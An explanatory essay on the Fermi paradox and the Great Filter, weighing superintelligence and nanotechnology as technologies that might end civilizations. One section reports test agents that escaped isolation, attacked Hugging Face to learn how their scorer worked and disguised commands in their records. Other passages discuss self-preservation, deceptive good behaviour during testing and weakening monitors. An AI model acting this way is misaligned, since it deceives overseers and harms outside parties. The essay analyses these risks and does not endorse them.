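# Superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology as reasons why technological civilizations may end before they spread into space

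## The empty sky and what could end a civilization before it spreads

Nobody has found a sign of a civilization beyond Earth, an absence known as the Fermi observation. Radio telescopes have recorded no transmission that astronomers attribute to one, nobody has identified a probe or a settlement in the Solar System, and natural processes account well for how the stars and galaxies look. Some scientists and philosophers explain this by supposing that civilizations arise elsewhere but destroy themselves with a technology they create before they settle other worlds. In the middle of the twentieth century, nuclear weapons were the obvious candidate. The two technologies mentioned most often after them, neither of which exists yet, are artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than its makers, and molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing by machines that build with single molecules.

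### The Fermi observation

The name goes back to a lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, and his companions understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones's 1985 Los Alamos report, collects letters from the three men who ate with him. One of them, Herbert York, recalled that Fermi estimated the chances of Earth-like planets, of life and of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times. York also recalled three reasons why they might not have come: interstellar flight might be impossible, nobody might think it worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough. He told Jones to discount his account of these reasons because his memory of them was hazy. The idea that civilizations die too soon may therefore be as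 old as the question, but the evidence for that is weak.

The empty sky is puzzling because the Milky Way is much older than the estimated time needed to spread across it. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and, according to Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, about 13 billion years old. A ship at one percent of the speed of light would cross it in ten million years, less than a thousandth of that age. Settlers would take longer because they would stop to build. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, considered a wave of von Neumann probes, uncrewed craft that land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, build copies of themselves and send them on. He estimated that the wave would take twenty million years at one percent of light speed and a couple of million at ten percent. Vidal and colleagues cite longer estimates for exploring the whole disk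 of the Galaxy, from 50 million to a billion years.

*Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) cites calculations that put the median age of Earth-like planets in the Galaxy at about 6.4 billion years, compared with 4.5 billion for Earth. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) gives an average of about 7 billion years for rocky planets. If technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, a typical civilization would have a head start of roughly two billion years, which is longer than even the slowest travel estimate.

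Bostrom thought it unlikely that all advanced civilizations would prefer to stay at home, which is one possible explanation for the empty sky. Most matter and energy lies off the home planet. A civilization that declines to expand could also change its mind after fifty thousand years without affecting the timing, and a single expansionist civilization would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

Researchers disagree about how much the observation proves. *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, a 1985 paper, called the inference from "nobody has seen them" to "they do not exist" a logical fallacy that the observational record does not support. Vidal and colleagues object that nobody has yet searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits. This is fair for much of the search, since a radio survey detects only civilizations that happen to be transmitting at the right time, and a small probe in the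 asteroid belt could easily escape notice. The objection is much weaker against large-scale settlement. As Crawford points out, if anyone had ever taken over Earth for their own purposes, life here would not have developed undisturbed and produced us. The Fermi observation therefore firmly establishes only that nobody has thoroughly settled this part of the Galaxy.

### The Drake equation

Most discussion of how many civilizations there ought to be starts from a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961, as the agenda for a meeting at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia:

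$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that we could detect now. The table explains the other terms. Its right-hand column gives the ranges that Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, took from an earlier calculation by Sandberg and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning | Range |
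|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| $f_p$ | Fraction of those stars that have planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| $n_e$ | Planets per system with an environment suitable for life | 0.1 to 1 |
| $f_l$ | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | almost 1 down to practically zero |
| $f_i$ | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
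| $f_c$ | Fraction of those on which a detectable technology develops | 0.01 to 1 |
| $L$ | Average time for which such a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion years |

The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* compares the Drake equation to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who arrive each year by the number of years a student stays. The first six terms together give the number of new detectable civilizations per year, which corresponds to the number of freshmen, and L is how many years a civilization stays detectable. The scientists at Green Bank guessed that about one new civilization appears each year. Drake assumed that each would last 10,000 years on average, which makes N equal to 10,000.

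Astronomers have since estimated the planetary terms reasonably well, but they have no comparable way to estimate L. Humanity is the only known case, and it has spent less than a century broadcasting at power levels that a neighbour might pick up. L is often read as the lifespan of a civilization, but a civilization may be detectable for a shorter or longer time than it exists. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) notes that a civilization drops out of the count not only when it perishes but also when it moves on from the technology that made it detectable. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a technosignature (an observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal or the waste heat of vast structures) may also far outlast the civilization that produced it.

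Crawford's arithmetic shows that a short L could explain why radio searches have found nothing, but less easily explains the absence of probes or settlers. Suppose that one civilization arises each year and that L is 1,000 years. Then about 1,000 exist now, only about one star in a hundred million has one, and the nearest is probably several thousand light years away. Radio searches could well have missed them all. But at that rate, about ten billion civilizations have arisen over the history of the Galaxy, and each had some chance to send out probes or settlers before it ended.

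The average lifetime, L, is not enough to determine whether any of the ten billion civilizations had time to spread. L is 1,000 years if every civilization lasts exactly that long, but also if one in a million lasts a billion years and the rest vanish at once. In the second case, ten thousand civilizations had ample time to fill the Galaxy, yet N is the same. The Drake equation has no term for spreading from star to star, so it cannot distinguish a galaxy in which every civilization dies young from one in which nearly all do.

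### Hanson's Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observed that life on Earth has tended to move into every niche it could reach, and that a species can spread even if only a few of its members try. He therefore expected that, if nothing prevented them, some of humanity's descendants would begin to colonize the planets and then the stars within a million years at most. He counted among the possible colonists self-reproducing machine intelligences that weigh less than a kilogram and depend on nanotechnology, which he thought possible within a few centuries.

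Colonists of this kind would leave marks. They might turn asteroids into solar collectors or enclose whole stars in Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's light. Yet nobody has disassembled Jupiter or the Sun, and the nearby stars look natural. Hanson concluded that among the billion trillion stars in our past universe, none had given rise to a civilization that got that far. He set out the path as nine steps, while noting that the list was incomplete:

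1. a suitable star system, with organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. the stage humanity has reached
9. a "colonization explosion", an expansion at close to the speed of light that has grown too large for any single disaster to stop

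Each step from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space has a plausible account that makes it look reasonably likely. Together, those accounts predict a universe full of colonists, which we don't see, so at least one of them must be wrong. Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes completing all the steps extremely improbable.

The probabilities of the steps multiply, and the filter can be concentrated in one step or spread across several, so a theory of self-destruction may explain only part of it. Hanson noted that even if only one world in a million at our stage escaped a devastating war or ecological disaster, most of the filter would remain unexplained. A billion trillion stars is 10^21, and a one-in-a-million escape rate accounts for only six of those 21 powers of ten. He expected to find most of the filter in the evolution of life and intelligence.

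If the filter is early, lying before the stage humanity has reached, then humanity has already passed it and may have few rivals. If it is late, lying after that stage, then many civilizations have come as far as humanity and almost none went on to spread. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) expect living planets to be abundant and signs of technology rare if the filter is late, which is why Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. They report that critics, some of them at the symposium where they presented the discussion, reject the scheme because the search has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues reply that astronomers could have missed a faint radio signal but would have noticed a colonization explosion by now. This reply is sound for expansions as conspicuous as the ones Hanson described, but it would not cover a civilization that spread quietly.

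### Existential risk and the two technologies

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The definition also applies to another planet if we substitute that planet's intelligent life. The harm must be permanent to explain the Fermi observation. A delay of a few thousand years would not be enough because, as Bostrom wrote in 2008, a species on an older planet could fail a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. Hanson noticed that the Drake equation obscures this point because it leaves out the possibility that a civilization returns after it collapses.

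The definition also implies that a catastrophe can be existential in Bostrom's sense without necessarily being a filter in Hanson's. It can wipe out a species and all it hoped for, and still leave something intelligent in its place.

Artificial superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds its makers in nearly every kind of thinking, including research and strategy. The fear is that it could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to do so, killing the person who asked.

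Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing with molecular assemblers, proposed machines that build objects by placing molecules in chosen positions. It has little in common with today's nanomaterials. A replicator is a machine that can build a working copy of itself from the materials around it. The consumption of the biosphere by runaway replicators is called ecophagy or, more popularly, grey goo. In 2002 Bostrom ranked sudden causes of extinction roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

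Both technologies entered the debate within weeks of the idea of the Great Filter. Hanson announced an early version of his essay in August 1996 on the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of technological progress. In a message of 20 August headed *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) apologized for rewriting it so often that ten readers had probably read ten different versions. Three days later, Nick Bostrom asked why humanity should escape a doom that millions of similar civilizations had not. Hanson replied that it depended on how large the remaining filter was, and that there might not be much anyone could do.

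On 21 September another subscriber, Hara Ra (1996), suggested in the message *Re: The Great Filter* that the filter might lie ahead. Hara Ra wrote that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain or eliminate ruthless systems, "or the whole thing comes down", and that a vicious kind of grey goo might be very hard to resist. Hanson replied the same day that if the filter lay ahead, humanity had only a 1 in 10^20 chance of starting an expanding wave of colonization, and people should become obsessed with finding and avoiding disaster scenarios.

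Hara Ra's suggestion was a few lines long and didn't explain why every civilization would fail in this way. Hanson's odds hold only if the entire filter lies ahead. Each improbable step that life on Earth has already taken improves the odds.

### Three tests for a late filter

A danger can be grave for humanity without explaining the empty sky. To explain it, a technology would have to meet three conditions. Two come from Bostrom's 2008 essay, and the third follows from Hanson's definition of the filter.

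1. Nearly every sufficiently advanced civilization must meet the danger.
2. The danger must stop nearly all the civilizations that meet it.
3. Nothing that spreads visibly may remain afterwards.

Bostrom used the first two conditions to set aside asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. These may destroy many civilizations, but some would be lucky enough to escape and could go on to colonize space. He thought a technological discovery was a more promising explanation, because it is not far-fetched that every advanced civilization eventually makes the same discovery and that it is almost always fatal.

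Ćirković was less impressed by explanations of this type. He argued that one old civilization dying in a nuclear war does not explain the empty sky, and that saying they all die this way requires a great many separate causes, on separate planets, to have the same result. He preferred explanations with few independent causes, such as a gamma-ray burst that sterilizes a large part of the Galaxy at once. A defender of the technological filter can reply that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so if they make some device both easy to discover and impossible to survive, the separate disasters have a common cause. This is a good reply in principle, but the defender must still show that the device is that easy to discover and that deadly for creatures with any biology and any politics.

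Extinction alone can explain the empty sky only if almost every civilization perishes, because one survivor would be enough to fill the Galaxy. If a billion civilizations arise and 99 percent of them perish, ten million are left. If 99.9999 percent perish, a thousand are left. The expected number of survivors falls below one only if each civilization's chance of survival is less than one in a billion.

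The three tests can go into a single expression. Let n be the number of civilizations that reach our stage, a the fraction that meet the danger, b the fraction of those that it stops, and c the fraction of the stopped ones that leave nothing visibly spreading behind. If every other civilization sooner or later spreads, the number that should be visible is

$$n \times (1 - a\,b\,c)$$

If n is a billion and each of the three fractions is 0.99, almost thirty million civilizations should be visible. Even when two of the fractions are exactly 1, a small shortfall in the third leaves many civilizations. For example, if the danger is always fatal and never leaves anything behind, but one civilization in a thousand never meets it, a million still survive.

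Two things weaken the requirement. Few survivors may care to expand, though if only one in a thousand did, the ten million survivors in the first example would still include ten thousand expansionists. More important, n is unknown. If the early steps are so hard that only a hundred civilizations ever arise, a danger that destroys 99 percent of them leaves one, so a late filter of quite ordinary strength would be enough. With Crawford's ten billion civilizations, the filter would have to be ten times stricter than with a billion. How strong the late filter must be therefore depends on how strong the early one was, which is also unknown.

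The two technologies seem to differ most on the third test. Bostrom's 2008 list of possible filters included both a superintelligence with destructive goals and weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, but he did not ask what either would leave behind. Replicators that destroy all life on a planet but cannot leave it would produce a dead world, which is hard to tell from a distance from one that never had life. In contrast, the superintelligence in Bostrom's 2002 example rebuilds an entire solar system. Hanson had counted machine intelligences as colonists from the start, so in his terms a civilization whose machines replace it and then spread into space has passed through the filter.

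A late filter also has to act before the space-faring stage, when a civilization, biological or machine, can sustain itself away from its home planet. Hanson wrote that a devastating war would probably have to come before a civilization had spread across its solar system, and that an ecological collapse would have to come before it could move beyond its biology, for instance through machine intelligence.

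## How a superintelligence is argued to end the civilization that builds it

The argument that a superintelligence would end the civilization that builds it combines five claims:

1. AI systems can take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement.
2. A highly capable AI can have almost any goal, including one its makers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.
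4. An AI that pulls far enough ahead can gain a lead that nobody can reverse.
5. An AI with such a lead kills its makers or permanently takes control away from them.

Rapid self-improvement is the least essential of these, because a superintelligence that took a century to build could still have the wrong goals. Faster improvement leaves people less time to notice mistakes and makes it more likely that one system will surpass all the others. A separate argument, in which states give AI control of weapons and lose control of a war, does not depend on superintelligence.

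### AI research that speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good implicitly assumed each AI would build a better successor.

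In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assess how likely an intelligence explosion is, meaning that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most advanced systems. The paper focuses on software because a company can start using better software almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

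The process starts with a large increase in research labour. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day, and an AI uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

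More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues capture both effects in a formula from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. As the software improves, this growth rate rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

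Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

There are good reasons to distrust this number. The formula implies that infinitely many doublings, each shorter than the last, would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, and nobody knows whether that would happen before or after AI became superintelligent. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range for r also extends below 1. The historical estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the same period and may have caused some of the gains attributed to software.

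Physical limits could slow progress further. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest models. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord emphasizes such delays in each round of the feedback loop, and finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so his finding doesn't rule out very fast progress.

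According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. These findings do not show what a much more capable system would try to do.

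### Goals that need not match the makers'

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, presented the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He imagined an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi forever. He thought such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values.

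People find this hard to accept partly because they imagine other minds as versions of their own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), gave the example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently hadn't asked why a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find a human attractive. Bostrom added that an alien would at least have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or offspring, whereas an AI need not care about any of these.

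Some philosophers would reply that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Bostrom answered that a machine could be very good at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. He used Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom's answer is a good one, because the danger comes from the ability to plan, not from wisdom in some fuller sense.

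A more serious difficulty is that the thesis concerns only which goals a superintelligence could have. Developers train their systems to be helpful and test the results, rather than picking goals at random, and Bostrom allowed that designers might succeed in giving a superintelligence the goal they had chosen. To conclude that a superintelligence will probably have the wrong goal, we must also assume that developers cannot reliably control what goals a system acquires.

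Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend that premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting an enormous number of parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. The system may score well because it pursues something that merely correlated with high scores during training. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

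It is less clear whether a trained system has a single goal of this kind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), a commentary on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, points out that his defence of orthogonality appeals to final goals that are stable and override everything else. Bostrom supposed only that a programmer could build an AI with such goals. A system with many weak, shifting tendencies might still do harm, but it would be harder to predict that it would systematically work against its makers.

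### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a machine that only calculates pi would not be safe, because goal-seeking systems of any design tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His paper discusses five such aims, and the pi machine has a reason to adopt each of them.

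| Intermediate aim | Why it helps a machine that calculates pi |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | If someone switches the machine off, it calculates no more digits |
| Keeping its final goal | If someone gives it a new goal, it will stop working on pi |
| Greater intelligence | It can find faster ways to calculate |
| Better technology | It can build better computers from the same materials |
| More resources | It can build more computers |

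None of this requires a superintelligence to be greedy or fear death. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people have an urge to fill out a tax return, but many do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Bostrom argued that an AI could keep using resources even if its goal, like many goals, were too small to need a planet's worth of them. An AI that had to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue if it had nothing better to do and checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

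Designers could keep that last condition from holding by penalizing the AI for using resources, or by having it stop once it is reasonably sure. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that would limit an AI's power, such as using as few resources as possible. Instrumental convergence is therefore a tendency, and someone could in principle design a system that lacks it. Defenders of the argument can answer that such restraint has to survive training, and that customers will pay for systems that finish long and difficult projects without giving up. Training a system to persist in this way strengthens the tendency.

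### A lead that nobody can reverse

Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive enough advantage to shape the future of Earth-originating life according to its own preferences. An AI with the wrong goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would have good reason to cooperate with humanity until it had that advantage. If it then expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he wrote, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave with more power.

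According to Chan and colleagues, a lead over rivals could grow because companies, states and branches of government restrain one another only as long as none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. AI may also speed up attack more than defence. It could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with no serious rivals to develop molecular nanotechnology or something better, which would make it less dependent on human factories.

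The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because people had to reorganize factories around it. They also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world, and argue that people can limit an AI's power however intelligent it is. In their view, nobody would put a system in charge of anything important before it had proved reliable in less important work, and a system that interpreted its instructions absurdly would fail that test early on.

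Chan and colleagues accept part of this. Even a superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments, specialized materials and regulators. It might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it was superhuman at everything else, which would give people time to respond, and rivals might catch up before any leader's advantage became decisive. These points seriously weaken the scenario in which an AI takes over the world within a week of emerging in a laboratory.

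Testing, restricted access and slow adoption offer less protection against a slower loss of control. A reliability test is of little use if the system can tell it is being tested and behaves well until it no longer has to. An AI could also take access it was not given, and competition may tempt companies to rely on a system before they understand it. Slow adoption matters a great deal to people alive today, but it makes little difference to the Fermi observation, since a civilization that loses control after 500 years has still failed to reach the stars. The objection weakens superintelligence as an explanation for the empty sky only if people can stay in control indefinitely, or at least until some of them have left the planet.

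Bostrom gave two reasons why an AI with such a lead might kill people. They might threaten its plans, and their bodies and surroundings consist of matter it could use. It could also kill people unintentionally, by covering the land with machines or warming the planet with their waste heat. Until it could replace them, it would need people to run power stations and chip factories, but this would only give it a reason to wait. Leaving humanity alone would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, but that would protect us only if the AI placed some value, however small, on sparing us.

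Besides extinction, Chan and colleagues mention the marginalization of humanity, which would leave people alive but unable to decide their own future. Permanent marginalization would count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. It could also stop the AI's makers from settling other worlds, although it would not stop the AI from doing so.

### War without a superintelligence

AI could also end a civilization by making its wars impossible to control, and it would only have to be fast and trusted to do so. Suppose that two rival states use AI to detect attacks and direct their weapons. Each fears that the other's systems will react faster than a general can, so each removes human approval from one decision after another. Then one side's system mistakes a test launch or a routine probe for an attack and strikes back. The other side's system responds, and the exchange is over before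 any leader understands how it started.

Human judgment has been a safeguard before. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automatic system that relied only on the sensors would have passed the alarm on or acted on it.

War could also come before anyone builds a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues warn that if a state seemed about to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or take preemptive action. They recommend that states share information about incidents, negotiate limits on destabilizing systems and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

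States have an interest in keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, and better detection could reduce false alarms. Chan and colleagues add that AI could make the world more stable if it helped defenders more than attackers. But a president who has four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation controls the decision only formally. The protection human approval offers depends on how long people have to think and whether they have information from any other source.

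This argument does not fully explain the empty sky, because even a very destructive nuclear war might leave survivors in remote places. Their descendants could rebuild over a few thousand years, a trivial delay on the timescale of the Galaxy. To explain the empty sky, the war would have to kill everyone, permanently damage the planet, or happen again each time a civilization recovered. But war explains why nothing spreads afterwards better than a takeover does, since missiles and drones that cannot repair or reproduce themselves would soon stop working.

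### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently, most of the argument about misaligned AI rested on thought experiments. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

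Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for the safety research group Redwood Research. OpenAI had assigned each agent to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared storage system, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

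The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they had wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by an unintended route. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They also experimented with falsifying their own records. About 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands that the agents had disguised. These commands all appear to have been small tests.

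The incident fits instrumental convergence well in some respects. The agents started with the narrow aim of getting a passing score and went on to seek access, information, allies and ways to hide what they had done. They showed less sign of self-preservation. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of success, because the results would help the others, and several ended their own runs this way. This is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than it may seem, because Bostrom had predicted that software agents, which can copy themselves exactly, might care less about the survival of one copy than about the survival of their goals.

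There is much less evidence that the agents opposed humanity. The investigators found that wherever the agents wrote about altering records, they aimed to fool the scorer and not people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise described the episode as an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. That finding supports the premise that developers don't fully control what their systems learn to pursue, but it doesn't show that the systems had learned any lasting goal beyond the task.

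The investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model themselves, and they relied heavily on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack to search the records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that a full inquiry would need access to the models and their training data, and ideally new training runs that leave out parts of the data to see what changes.

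Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that AI systems did six months earlier. She thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor for it, and gradually gain control of the company as people handed it more work. Governments and armies that depended on those models might then lose power too.

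Cotra's account describes a concrete way for agents to gain an irreversible lead without a sudden leap in intelligence. However, the agents would have to do something new at each stage. They would have to keep a common purpose across generations of models, hide from people and not just from a scorer, and hold on to computers that people could still switch off. The July agents did none of this for long, and activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended.

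### How the developers rate the danger

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability in fields such as hacking and biological weapons. A high rating means that a model could help cause severe harm. It does not give the probability that the model would try to, or the probability of extinction. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI acknowledged a need to go beyond the framework. The newsletter also quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". This is evidence that misalignment persists in newer systems, although Altman gave no measure of how serious it is.

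Some experts have become more worried. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The change is significant given his earlier views. But his warning is a judgment about systems that do not exist yet, and nobody died in the July attack, the most serious incident so far.

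## What molecular assemblers are and whether they can be built

Molecular nanotechnology can help explain why we see no other civilizations only if molecular assemblers are physically possible. Chemists and engineers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether anyone could build one, and a Canadian company has recently reported experiments that are directly relevant to the question.

### How an assembler would work

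In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid bump into one another at random until some of them react. Forrest, in *Molecular manufacturing and technology planning*, contrasts this with molecular nanotechnology, in which a machine under the control of a program would bring individual molecules together at a chosen angle, so that they react at one particular place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the assembler to an industrial robot. It would repeat a short cycle:

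1. An arm picks up a tool, a molecule with a reactive group of atoms at its tip.
2. The arm moves the tip to a chosen site on the object under construction.
3. It pushes the tip towards the site until a chemical bond forms.
4. It pulls back. If the group now holds more tightly to the object than to the tool, the group stays behind.
5. A sensor checks the result, and the arm takes a fresh tool.

Making bonds in this way is called mechanosynthesis. A tool can also remove atoms if its tip binds them more tightly than the object does.

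In Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop*, Chris Phoenix, an advocate of the technology, argues that the arm need not be perfectly accurate. He reasons that two atoms either form a strong chemical bond or don't, so small errors of position wouldn't add up from step to step the way they do when a machinist cuts metal.

An assembler would also need power, instructions and a way to deal with mistakes. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Molecular engineering* (1981), pointed out that nature already has molecular motors, such as the one that turns a bacterium's tail, and suggested that an ordinary computer could steer molecular machines with electrical signals. He accepted that heat and radiation would always cause some errors. If the machine inspects its work and rejects what is faulty, the error rate that remains is roughly

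$$\text{final error rate} \approx \text{raw error rate} \times \text{fraction of errors that inspection misses}$$

If one bond in a thousand goes wrong and inspection misses one error in a thousand, about one bond in a million stays wrong. Some cells copy their DNA with only about one error per hundred billion letters.

### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

Self-copying machines and molecular machines began as separate ideas. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. It would follow the instructions on a tape to build a new machine from a stock of parts, then copy the tape and put the copy into the new machine. Because the machine copies the tape separately, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a lecture,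 *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules.

In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed building machines from molecules up. Bacteria can already make proteins to order, so engineers could design proteins that fold into machine parts and let those parts assemble themselves in water. The protein machines would then build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, and these could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

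At the time, chemists could not predict how a natural protein folds. Drexler replied that an engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably, and has an enormous number to choose from. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10^1300 sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, about 10^600 would be left.

Drexler brought the idea to a wide audience in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which also warned of its dangers. He called the machines assemblers and, according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, wrote that they would "be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". In 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. Advocates still rely on its calculations, which were for machines that nobody could make at the time.

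### Nanomaterials, factories and replicators

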